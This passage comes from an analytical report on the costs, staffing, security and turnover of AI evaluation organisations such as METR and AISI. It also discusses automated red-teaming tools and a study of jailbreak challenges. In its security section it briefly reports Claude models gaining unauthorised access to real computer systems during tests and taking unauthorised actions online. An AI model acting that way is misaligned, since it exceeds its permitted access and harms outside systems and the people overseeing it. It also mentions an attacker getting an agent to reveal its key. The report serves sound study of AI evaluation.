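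A baseline can also mislead if the evaluator chooses or pays people badly. Kwa and co-authors think that METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, rather than for somebody who already knew the project. An evaluator therefore needs both the money to run this kind of study and someone who can design it.

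Computing infrastructure requires staff as well as machines. In spring 2026, METR hired some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time, along with an experienced chief operating officer.

Legal work begins with access agreements, but some tests need separate legal advice. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, so a tester cannot check an image model by asking for them. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, mentions the indirect method of testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children.

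Biological and cyber work can require staff with security clearance and premises where they can keep secret material. AISI says that detailed models of how an attack might happen often depend on highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A government institute can draw on the state's national security experts. A nonprofit would have to find cleared staff and suitable premises itself, or leave that part of the work to a partner.

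### The work in one red-team exercise

Ofcom found that no company publishes the full cost of a red-team exercise, so it estimated the cost of a fictional exercise. In it, a large social media service popular with children tests whether its new chatbot would produce content that encourages eating disorders. The team of 12 consists of an AI specialist, a specialist in this type of harm and ten technologists. They write some attacks by hand and use a language model to turn these into 10,000 prompts.

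| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 21 |
| Run the attacks | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 30 |
| Write the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

The team spends 43 days, or 30% of the total, preparing before it runs any attacks. Ofcom assumes that this is the company's first exercise and expects later ones to cost less. For instance, a team that had already tested the same chatbot for another kind of harm could reuse some of its methods and software.

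The estimate leaves out computing, because a large company can use machines it already owns. Ofcom warns that smaller companies and independent testers may not be able to do this. The estimate also leaves out the cost of fixing any problems the team finds. For an independent evaluator, 143 person-days is therefore too low an estimate for a first exercise, even one that covers a single type of harm.

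Real exercises have used many more people, mostly for short periods. According to Ofcom, Meta used 350 red-teamers for Llama 2, only about 20 of them from an internal team. OpenAI had 50 experts spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4, apparently for about $100 an hour. Their fees would total $50,000 to $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of a permanent organisation. Both models are now old, and fees for rare specialists may have risen since.

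### The average cost of an assessment

Let F be an organisation's fixed cost for a year, m the number of assessments it carries out in that year, and v the marginal cost of each one. The average cost of an assessment is:

F/m + v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is $6 million and v is $0.5 million.

| Assessments a year | Share of fixed cost, each | Average cost, each | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
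| 2 | $3.0 million | $3.5 million | $7 million |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $1.7 million | $8.5 million |
| 10 | $0.6 million | $1.1 million | $11 million |
| 20 | $0.3 million | $0.8 million | $16 million |
| 40 | $0.15 million | $0.65 million | $26 million |

An organisation with a budget of $6 million could build everything it needed but would have no money left to test a model. Roughly doubling the budget from $8.5 million to $16 million increases the number of assessments it can carry out each year from five to 20, so each one costs less than half as much.

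The savings eventually become small. Going from five assessments to six lowers the average cost by $200,000, but going from 20 to 21 lowers it by only about $14,000. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which the average cost stops falling noticeably, so it depends on what counts as noticeable. If doubling the number of assessments must lower the average cost by at least 20% to count, the minimum efficient scale is 1.5 × F/v, or 18 assessments a year in this example. If the threshold is 10%, it is 4 × F/v, or 48.

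The ratio of F to v therefore matters more than either number alone, and v differs greatly between kinds of assessment. AISI has described three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. The next adds some manual work and takes a similar time. The most demanding can take several weeks and may include full red-teaming by experts, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. AISI uses worrying results from one tier to decide whether to go on to the next.

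With F still at $6 million and the threshold at 20%, an evaluator would need to do 90 assessments a year to reach its minimum efficient scale if each cost $0.1 million, but only about five if each cost $2 million. A small organisation that does a few deep investigations can therefore be quite efficient, while one that runs quick automated tests needs many customers or a very cheap set of tests.

The formula has two limits. Developers decide how many models an evaluator can test, so an organisation with the money for 20 assessments may get access for only eight. F also depends on the range of subjects. An evaluator that adds biology to its work on hacking needs new tasks, new experts and perhaps new premises, so its average cost may rise even as it grows.

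### Why the fixed costs return

Salaries, rent and replacing staff who leave are recurring fixed costs. Test suites can be too, because a suite may need replacing within a year or two. Once models succeed at nearly every task, evaluators can no longer use the suite to distinguish between them or to measure how far their abilities extend beyond it.

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, or about every 143 days using only models from 2024. If a new suite had enough tasks up to eight times as long as the best model's current horizon, models would reach the end of it after three doublings, which would take about 20 months at the slower rate or 14 months at the faster one.

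In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the measurements more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the plausible range fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Using estimates saves a lot of money, but any errors in them also distort the measurement of what a model can do.

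Models quickly outgrew even the larger suite. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its risk report found that agents were completing some software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Agents could easily check their own progress on these projects, and they did worse on work that needed strategic judgement. An evaluator therefore has to pay for tasks that are longer and harder to score.

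A suite that costs S to build and lasts T years adds S/T to each year's fixed cost, so a shorter useful life raises F. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suite costs $6 million and everything else costs $3 million a year.

| Useful life of the suite | Yearly fixed cost | Average cost at 5 assessments | Average cost at 20 assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $6 million | $1.7 million | $0.8 million |
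| 1 year | $9 million | $2.3 million | $0.95 million |
| 6 months | $15 million | $3.5 million | $1.25 million |

If the test suite lasts six months instead of two years, each assessment costs the smaller organisation $1.8 million more and the larger one $0.45 million more. Using the 20% threshold, the minimum efficient scale rises from 18 to 45 assessments. Faster progress in AI therefore favours larger evaluators, unless small ones can share suites or specialise in tests that last longer.

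### The rising price of running tests

Running a suite on a new model also costs money. METR ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks, or roughly 1,360 runs per agent. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined records of the prices companies charge for models with data on how much text the models processed during three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering.

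Researchers found that a fixed level of performance became about 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can be true because better models often do far more computing for each answer. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, that score costs 10 times as much as the old one did. Evaluators of dangerous abilities usually have to test the best models, so the falling price of older ones helps them little.

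Running the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars for some models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run an expensive setting of its o3 model on a set of puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues say that such costs make independent benchmarking too expensive for many academics and have helped private firms with more capital take over some of it. The yearly growth rates are rough because only five to seven record-setting models were available for each benchmark. Benchmarks in which agents work for hours probably cost even more.

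Computing costs belong mostly to v, the marginal cost of an assessment, because the evaluator pays them again for each model. When they rise, it becomes harder for a small evaluator to exist, but its relative cost disadvantage shrinks. Suppose that computing accounts for $0.1 million of the $0.5 million marginal cost in the first example, and that it triples every year. After two years, computing costs $0.9 million and v is $1.3 million. An assessment then costs $2.5 million for an organisation that does five a year and $1.6 million for one that does 20. Both pay more than before, but the smaller one now pays about 1.6 times as much per assessment as the larger, down from 2.1 times.

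Developers often remove much of this cost by letting evaluators use their models for free. This greatly helps small nonprofits, but it makes them depend on the developers for access they could not easily afford to buy.

### What shared tools cover

An evaluator no longer has to write all its own testing software. AISI created Inspect, a free tool open to anyone, which sends prompts to a model, manages long conversations, gives an agent its tools and grades the results. METR's cloud platform, Hawk, is also free, and at least one government unit uses it. A new group can start from these so that its engineers can work on the tests themselves.

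Some test content is also free. MLCommons, an industry and research group, released a trial safety benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and the Allen Institute for AI has shared 100,000 prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text. Such collections are useful for a first look at a chatbot but much less useful for finding out whether an agent could break into a company's network. Because the prompts are public, a developer can also train its model on them.

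METR keeps most of its HCAST tasks private and gives out only a small subset on request, so free software cannot easily include the most valuable tests. A new evaluator still has to write its own tasks or persuade another organisation to share theirs, and METR would have good reason to ask about the evaluator's security first.

Shared tools also do not provide human baselines, expert judgement, legal advice, clearances or access to unreleased models. If free software lowered F from $6 million to $5 million in the first example, the average cost per assessment would fall from $1.7 million to $1.5 million for an organisation doing five assessments, and from $0.8 million to $0.75 million for one doing 20. The smaller organisation would save four times as much per assessment but still pay twice as much for each one.

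### Security at a small organisation

An evaluator with access to unreleased models is worth attacking even if it employs few people. METR sorts its data into four levels, from published results up to trade secrets, release dates and reports of incidents inside AI companies. Information barriers restrict the two most sensitive levels to certain staff. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls. METR (2026) still reported two incidents that it regarded as near-misses.

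The first incident began in March 2026, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The software, much of it written by an AI, had a flaw that silently switched the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal its key, a code that let METR use a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

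METR failed to notice because heavy traffic and strange error messages are normal when it tests unreleased models. The developer had also given it the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, made a sustained attempt to break into METR's systems. They used agents to search for weaknesses automatically, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could read a database of unpublished results, including some sensitive ones that should not have been there. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid them a reward. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or took any private data.

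METR shut down almost all its public services while it investigated the attack. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a head of security and bought more help from the security firm Calif. It also planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Two security employees would be nearly 6% of METR's staff of about 35, but less than 1% of a staff of 350. The larger organisation would need more than two, because it would have more researchers who could set up an unsafe server, but it probably wouldn't need 20.

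Mistakes in an evaluator's systems can also harm people outside the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a fault in the setup of a third party's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for the tests. AISI reported a separate incident in August 2026, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. AISI is one of the largest evaluators in the world, so size alone does not prevent such incidents. METR found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in the first scan of its own evaluations.

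### Moving staff between projects

Gooen (2023), in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, argues that another advantage of large organisations is that they can move people to wherever the work is. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and whose main funders support many small nonprofits. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah named Apollo Research and Redwood Research among the AI groups that a debate about mergers should consider.

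A manager in a large organisation can take people from several teams and start a new project within days. Nobody has the authority to do this across ten separate nonprofits. An employee who wants to work elsewhere for a few months may have to resign and spend two to six months applying for another job. Directors are even harder to move, because funders often support an organisation because of their relationship with its director. A large organisation can also close a weak project and keep its best people, while a small one whose only project has failed has a strong incentive to deny the failure.

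Part of a larger organisation's advantage is statistical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four evaluators each need ten testers in an average month, with a standard deviation of four. If each keeps enough staff for a month one standard deviation busier than average, it employs 14 people, and the four together employ 56. If their busy months are unrelated, their combined need averages 40 testers, with a standard deviation of only 4 × √4, or eight. One merged organisation could then offer the same margin with 48 people, because testers idle on one project could help on another.

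Greg S, who managed a small organisation, replied to Gooen in agreement and gave the example of ten groups that each get a six-month grant for one researcher. If someone falls ill, a whole line of work may stop. One organisation with the same money could hire five or six people for longer and share out the work. Others who replied questioned whether size was the real issue. A commenter called Jason pointed out that the funders had chosen to make short grants and could give small groups longer ones. He was right that longer grants would make jobs more secure, but a group of one would still have nobody to cover for an illness.

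Joel Tan noted that founders and early staff often work much harder when they feel that an organisation is theirs. Gooen answered that he would be less motivated in a mediocre organisation but could do well in a good one that gave him enough freedom. Joel McGuire cited a 2023 study by Akcigit and Goldschlag which found that inventors hired by established firms earned 12.6% more than those hired by young firms, while their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. Gooen doubted that the study had measured the inventions' value properly. If the result applies to evaluators, it matters more for inventing new kinds of test than for running existing ones reliably.

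Jason also worried that mergers would put too much power in a few hands. Angelina Li spent only ten minutes looking through a list of organisations for sensible mergers and found fewer than she had expected, partly because groups with similar aims often existed separately to try different approaches. Shah noted that the list left out most of the small AI groups. Gooen had written his essay quickly and asked readers to treat it with caution. The exchange is a useful collection of managers' experience, but nobody in it compared the output of merged and separate organisations.

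AI evaluators would probably gain less from pooling staff in practice than in theory. Several developers may release models in the same month, so that every team is busy at once. A virologist cannot easily replace a specialist in hacking. Security rules also limit pooling, because an evaluator that has promised to share a developer's secrets with only a few named people cannot give their work to whoever is free. Pooling should work best for engineers who maintain test infrastructure, since they do similar work on every project and may not need to see the most sensitive results.

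## Staff turnover and the shortage of evaluators

When a tester leaves, an evaluation organisation loses their work until it has hired a replacement and that person has learned the job. Managers can easily underestimate this loss, because a recruit in their first week and a colleague with five years' experience each add one to the headcount. How much a team can do therefore depends on how long people stay and how hard they are to replace, as well as on how many posts it can pay for.

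### What each departure costs

Let q be the share of staff who leave each year, v the time in years it takes to fill a vacancy, and r the time in years a recruit needs to learn the job. Assume that recruits produce half as much as experienced staff during that time. Each departure then costs v years of work while the post is empty and another r/2 years during training. The share of its capacity that the organisation loses is therefore about:

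q(v + r/2)

An imaginary evaluator has 30 staff, a quarter of whom leave each year. If it needs four months to fill each vacancy and six months to train each recruit, and recruits work at half capacity during training, it loses 0.25 × (1/3 + 1/4), or about 15%, of its staff time each year, equal to the work of four to five people. The table shows how the loss changes when one of these invented figures changes and the others stay the same.

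| Change | Share of capacity lost | Equivalent staff, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4.4 |
| Vacancies last two months | 10% | 3.1 |
| Vacancies last eight months | 23% | 6.9 |
| Training takes a year | 21% | 6.3 |
| 10% of staff leave each year | 6% | 1.8 |
| 40% of staff leave each year | 23% | 7.0 |

Taking eight months to fill each vacancy is about as damaging as losing 40% of the staff every year. Annual turnover of 25% is not extreme for this sort of work. Joshua Khavis, a University at Buffalo researcher who studies auditors, told Richter (2025) that turnover at accounting firms can easily exceed 20% a year.

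The formula slightly overstates the loss because it counts resignations from posts that are already vacant. Correcting for this lowers the loss in the example from 14.6% to 13.5%. But the formula also leaves out the time that experienced staff spend training recruits. If a colleague spends a fifth of their time training each one, the loss rises to about 17%. The formula also omits the loss of unwritten knowledge, such as why a test once gave strange results or whom to call at a developer when the connection to a model fails.

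### Why small teams are fragile

An organisation of six people and one of 600 can have the same turnover rate, but in a small organisation a single resignation can end work on a whole subject. If each virologist independently has a 25% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that an organisation loses all its virologists that year is 25% if it has one, about 6% if it has two and under 2% if it has three.

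These risks add up across subjects. An organisation that covers ten subjects with one specialist each has a 94% chance of losing at least one of them in a year. With three specialists per subject, the chance of losing all three in at least one subject falls to about 15%, but the organisation needs 30 people. A small organisation can get the same protection in each subject by covering fewer subjects, for example by employing three biologists and testing only biology.

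All these figures are correct only if people leave independently of each other, which they often don't. A grant may run out, a bad manager may drive several people away, or a developer may hire a whole group. Someone who leaves to start a company may invite colleagues to join. Suppose each of three specialists still has a 0.25 probability of leaving, but 0.05 of that comes from an event that would make all three leave at once. The chance of losing all three is then about 6%, nearly four times as high as if they left independently.

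A government can itself cause an evaluation body to lose much of its staff. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of American weapons. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The office sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

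Gaps then appeared in important fields such as electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in May 2025, and 90 came off it after the order. Some of the 90 had merged or ended, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. Staff also told GAO (2026), Congress's watchdog, that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests.

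Before the cuts, DOT&E had more than twice as many people as METR had in mid-2026. Its size would have protected it from a few unrelated resignations, but did not protect it from an order to cut staff. Several organisations with different funders would have been safer from such an order, since no single official could have cut them all.

### Money without enough people

METR has recently had difficulty finding researchers. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time, though most of its staff may earn much less.

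METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI laboratories. But as a nonprofit, METR has no company shares to offer on top of salary. Its hiring process can include a coding test, take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and about two days of in-person trial work. METR pays candidates for the tests and trials. Such thorough vetting is sensible for people who may handle a developer's secrets, but it probably means vacancies take longer to fill.

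Higher pay can reduce the number of people who leave, but an organisation on a fixed budget has to employ fewer people to afford it. If the imaginary evaluator raises everybody's pay by 10%, it can afford about 27 posts instead of 30. To do as much work as before, it would need to cut annual turnover from 25% to about 10%. A general pay rise would therefore often not be worth the money, though it might be worth paying a lot to keep the only specialist in a subject. An organisation with money it cannot spend, such as METR, can raise pay without giving up posts that it would otherwise fill.

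Raising pay does little to increase the number of qualified evaluators in the short term. If one organisation hires a tester from another, the total stays the same and both lose time, because the first has to train the new hire and the second has to fill a vacancy. The total grows only when organisations recruit from outside the field, and those recruits generally need longer training. An organisation may therefore have to accept longer training to fill its vacancies sooner.

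### Moves to and from AI laboratories

AI laboratories compete for many of the same people and can offer them high pay and access to unreleased models. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, Celia Ford describes several moves to laboratories. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left university posts for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Two philosophers also went to DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI.

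Ford reports that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics earn median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. She fears that outside critics who join a company, or hope to, will gradually come to think like its staff.

None of the people she names was working as an evaluator, so her examples are better evidence about independent expertise in general than about testing teams. The examples still matter because evaluators need outside specialists for short projects. A biologist or economist who joins a laboratory usually cannot test its rivals' models, and cannot test the laboratory's own models as an outsider.

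People also move from laboratories to evaluation organisations. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Someone who has seen how a laboratory trains and monitors its models will probably know better where to look for weaknesses. A tester who moves to a laboratory may also improve its in-house testing. The main loss is then to independent testing, and the public may be no less safe if the company listens to its new employee. But when most people move towards the companies, fewer remain outside who can check whether the companies listen.

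METR has been accused of taking talent from other safety work. It replies that only two or three of its employees worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. It says it tracks this when hiring because it doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

A critic argued that about half of METR's staff had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years and would probably be working on another AI safety project if METR didn't exist. METR admitted that the wording of its original claim was too strong, but replied that many of these people had been students or had worked in policy or grant-making. One joined straight after an undergraduate degree, and another was partway through a doctorate.

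Much of this disagreement is about which people count as scarce talent. METR counted technical researchers, because most of its own jobs are technical, and found that it had taken very little scarce talent. Its critics thought that good organisers, founders and communicators were at least as valuable, and by their count METR had taken a good deal. Both sides agreed that METR had drawn away fewer people than Anthropic had.

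### Changes at the top of government institutes

The American institute, CAISI, lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left less than a week after taking office. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, reports at the time suggested that the administration had forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned that July. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this left the institute without a permanent head. A government spokesperson confirmed the resignation, and the director of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The administration did not give a reason.

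If the reports about Burns are right, the case shows a difficulty for any government that wants to hire evaluators. The people who know most about the latest models have often worked for the companies that make them, so a rule against hiring former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. A government that hires them has to consider whether they will be fair to their old employer and its competitors.

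A director's departure can disrupt testing even if every tester stays. New heads may change priorities or need time to win developers' trust, which matters when developers give access voluntarily. It is hard to tell whether this happened at CAISI. The White House left CAISI out of a new programme on AI and cybersecurity in July 2026, but CAISI had published assessments of several Chinese models, so its technical work had not stopped.

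In Britain, the government named Jade Leung vice-chair of the AI Security Institute in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her appointment is not evidence that testers are leaving, and the American resignations are evidence of unstable leadership rather than high turnover among technical staff.

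### How turnover affects financial audits

Accounting firms provide much better data. They employ many thousands of auditors, lose many of them each year and sometimes approve accounts that later prove to be wrong. In *Audit-Employee Turnover, Audit Delivery, and Auditor-Client Realignment*, Khavis and Szerwo (2025) used the online job profiles of audit staff to measure turnover in individual offices of 20 large American accounting firms from 2010 to 2017. An earlier version of the research covered 412 offices and 4,825 clients, according to the University at Buffalo's *High turnover leads to more expensive, lower quality audits*.

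Audit offices with higher staff turnover delivered later, less thorough, more expensive and lower-quality audits. Their clients were more likely to change auditors, and tended to switch to ones with lower turnover. The effect depended on how senior the departing staff were and when they left. A resignation just before a deadline is presumably worse than one in a quiet month, and an AI evaluation organisation with a few days of access to a model would have even less time to find a replacement.

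*Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2022) used the résumés of more than 106,000 people who had worked for the four largest audit firms. Offices with higher turnover were more likely to have clients who later had to correct their published accounts, and more likely to give a wrong opinion on a client's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. The harm was greater when the leavers were experienced, the office was already short of staff or the clients were complex. It was smaller for clients that resembled the office's other clients, probably because more of the remaining staff knew that kind of business.

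An earlier version of *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality*, based on about 65,000 résumés, found that most of the harm to audit quality came from losing auditors with four to eight years of experience. These auditors know the work well and still do much of it themselves. The harm was also greater in large offices, which doesn't fit well with the view that size protects an organisation. Having many colleagues does not help much if none of them can do the missing person's job, and large offices may also have more complicated clients or rely more on their middle ranks to supervise juniors.

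An office may lose staff because it is badly run, and it would probably produce poor audits even if they stayed. The researchers partly dealt with this by using the supply of jobs elsewhere, which can draw people away from even a good office. Their results held, which makes it more likely that turnover itself lowers audit quality.

Staff turnover could do more damage to AI evaluators than to accounting firms, which follow detailed standards, keep files in a common format and can hire from a large pool of qualified people. AI evaluators have less detailed standards, less uniform files and fewer qualified people to hire. But a departure would do less damage to some AI tests, because they run almost the same way on every developer's model, whereas many auditors spend years on the same client's accounts.

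According to Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality*, a professor named Newton found that audits were better, more efficient and more profitable when more of the previous year's staff returned. Heavy workloads were associated with lower quality, especially among the most junior staff. Each resignation leaves more work for those who stay, which may make them want to leave too.

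Accounting firms have tried to keep staff by promoting them early. *Navigating Auditor Turnover* (Abramova, Hann and colleagues, 2025) found that this seemed to help people get jobs elsewhere rather than keep them for long. Many of those who left in their third year went into companies' own accounting departments, and most remained in the profession. An AI evaluation organisation that gives a promising tester a senior title may similarly help a laboratory spot them.

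### What happened to military red teams

The Pentagon's cyber red teams do work closer to AI red-teaming. They attack military networks and weapons during exercises and tests. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its 2016 annual report, the Pentagon had an "enviable share" of master-level operators seven years earlier. A significant number then left for private companies, often for higher pay and a more relaxed workplace. Demand for red teams more than doubled over the same period, and more requests went unmet.

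DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for 2018 again reported that many master-level red-teamers had left for jobs that paid better or required less travel. It found that the best teams had more work than they could handle, and several assessments that year had no red team available. One Army team took part in more than 200 events and met its objectives in most of them, but increasingly needed more time to do so. DOT&E warned that weak imitations of an enemy could give commanders false confidence.

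By 2021 the teams were "stretched thin by high demand", in the words of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*. The following year, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that the teams were quickly losing staff to companies that offered high salaries and remote work. The office recommended much higher pay, faster hiring, more remote work and more automation.

These reports are useful because they cover several years and come from an office that watched the teams at work. But DOT&E gives no turnover rate for the teams, and it had a reason to stress the shortage because it was asking for more resources. Demand was also growing so quickly that the teams would have been short of people even if nobody had left. They needed extra time partly because the networks they attacked had become harder to break into.

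The reports show that a large employer with an important mission can keep losing its best testers for years. Government AI institutes recruit similar people under similar pay limits, and the companies competing for them are richer.

### The case for moving people around

Staff who stay with one client for a long time can also become less useful. They may keep checking the places where they found problems last time, or become friendly with the people they are supposed to test. One remedy is to rotate staff regularly between clients.

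*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied this using 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought the factories' goods. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, excessive hours and locked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

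Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one member had audited the same factory before. Factories also improve after an audit, which could have produced the same pattern, so Short and her co-authors compared each factory with itself and controlled for the number of previous audits. The company said it assigned auditors based on languages, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so returning auditors probably weren't getting the better factories.

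It is less clear why returning auditors reported fewer violations. They may have overlooked new problems, gone easy on managers they knew, or taken bribes. They may also have learned which violations were too trivial to report, which would be harmless. The data include only what auditors reported, with no separate record of conditions in the factories.

Audit teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, although each further year added less and the benefit levelled off at around nine years. By the fitted formula, a team whose longest-serving member had five years of service would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Teams with more training also reported more violations, about one more for every seven extra courses. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

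The gain from experience was therefore much larger than the loss from familiarity. An organisation that replaces veterans with beginners to get a fresh perspective loses more than it gains. It would do better to rotate its veterans among clients, which is roughly what Short and colleagues recommend. However, some of the managers they interviewed liked sending auditors back to the same factory because it made the work faster and cheaper.

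Some regulators make rotation compulsory. California requires companies to change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions after six years. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years, although the firm can stay. Evidence is mixed on whether compulsory partner rotation improves audits. A new partner may question things the old one had come to accept, but at first knows less about the business. Newton's results on returning staff give reason to expect some loss, although he studied whole teams, and a firm that changes only the partner keeps most of the people who know the client.

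The military experience also shows the risk of moving people too quickly. DOT&E found that red teams that stayed on a network for a long time discovered serious weaknesses that more than ten years of short exercises had missed. A factory auditor can use much the same checklist everywhere, but a red-teamer may need weeks to understand one network. AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. Someone who runs a standard set of biology questions can switch developers easily, while someone who has learned how one company monitors its internal agents would have to start again at another.

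The turnover formula can roughly estimate the capacity lost to rotation, with no vacancy to count because the tester stays in the organisation. If each tester changes developer every two years and works at half output for two months after each move, the evaluator loses 0.5 × (1/6)/2, or about 4% of its capacity. These figures are illustrative, but the loss is small compared with the 15% that the imaginary evaluator loses to resignations. Testers usually find the fewest flaws in the last hours of a search, so 4% less testing time should normally reduce findings by less than 4%.

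An evaluator could keep some continuity by replacing one member of a team at a time. Short and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because they compared teams that had at least one returning member with teams that had none. Even one returning colleague might steer the others towards the old problems. A very small evaluator cannot rotate its only virologist without borrowing one from another organisation.

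## How automated testing changes the number of people needed

An evaluation organisation that cannot hire enough testers can give some of the work to AI systems, which can already write test questions, run attacks and read the results much faster than people and usually at lower cost. AI systems are less reliable at judging whether a result is real or important, so automation reduces the number of staff needed for those tasks much more than the number needed to judge results.

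### Which stages still need people

Microsoft automated because its testers had too many products to test. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain that each product also needed more testing than before, because newer systems handle images and sound and can act through other software. Testing everything by hand became "impractical", so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that helps testers attack AI systems automatically. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped them find serious flaws faster and cover more kinds of risk. Their account is good evidence that volume forced automation, but it doesn't show how many testers the tool replaced because they don't compare staffing before and after.

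People at Microsoft still decide what to test. A small model that cannot understand coded messages does not need to be tested with them, and a model that summarises patients' medical records deserves closer attention than the same model used for creative writing. Existing benchmarks also do not measure harms that nobody has thought of before. When newer models seemed more persuasive, somebody had to recognise that this might be dangerous before the team set one up to hold spoken conversations as a scammer.

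The table shows roughly how AI systems and people can now divide the work of an assessment.

| Stage | What AI systems can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Search earlier work and suggest ideas | Decide which harms matter most |
| Writing tests | Turn a few examples into thousands | Write the first examples and reject unrealistic tests |
| Running tests | Almost everything | Notice and repair faults in the set-up |
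| Reading transcripts | Search, sort and summarise them | Read the most important passages |
| Validating findings | Repeat tests and gather evidence | Check that a finding is real and look for what the search missed |
| Judging severity | Suggest a rating | Decide how much harm the flaw could do in real use |
| Dealing with the developer | Draft reports | Negotiate access, ask for missing data and agree on what to publish |

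### What automated attackers can do

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a public website where people practise breaking the defences of language models. The researchers' employer, Dreadnode, runs the site. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as making a model reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mix of methods, perhaps because people tended to combine methods when they were struggling with a challenge.

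An evaluator would probably gain less from automating than the gap in success rates between automated and manual sessions suggests. Mulla and colleagues partly used the number of attempts to decide which sessions were automated. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight, so somebody who typed five prompts and gave up would usually have counted as a manual failure. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people also had little reason to write a program for a challenge they could solve in a few minutes. This helps explain why successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated ones 11.6. The people who could write such programs may also have already been better attackers.

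Even so, the comparison shows how useful persistence can be. One program first succeeded on its 614th attempt. Few people would try that many times, and an organisation can leave a program running overnight without paying anyone to watch it.

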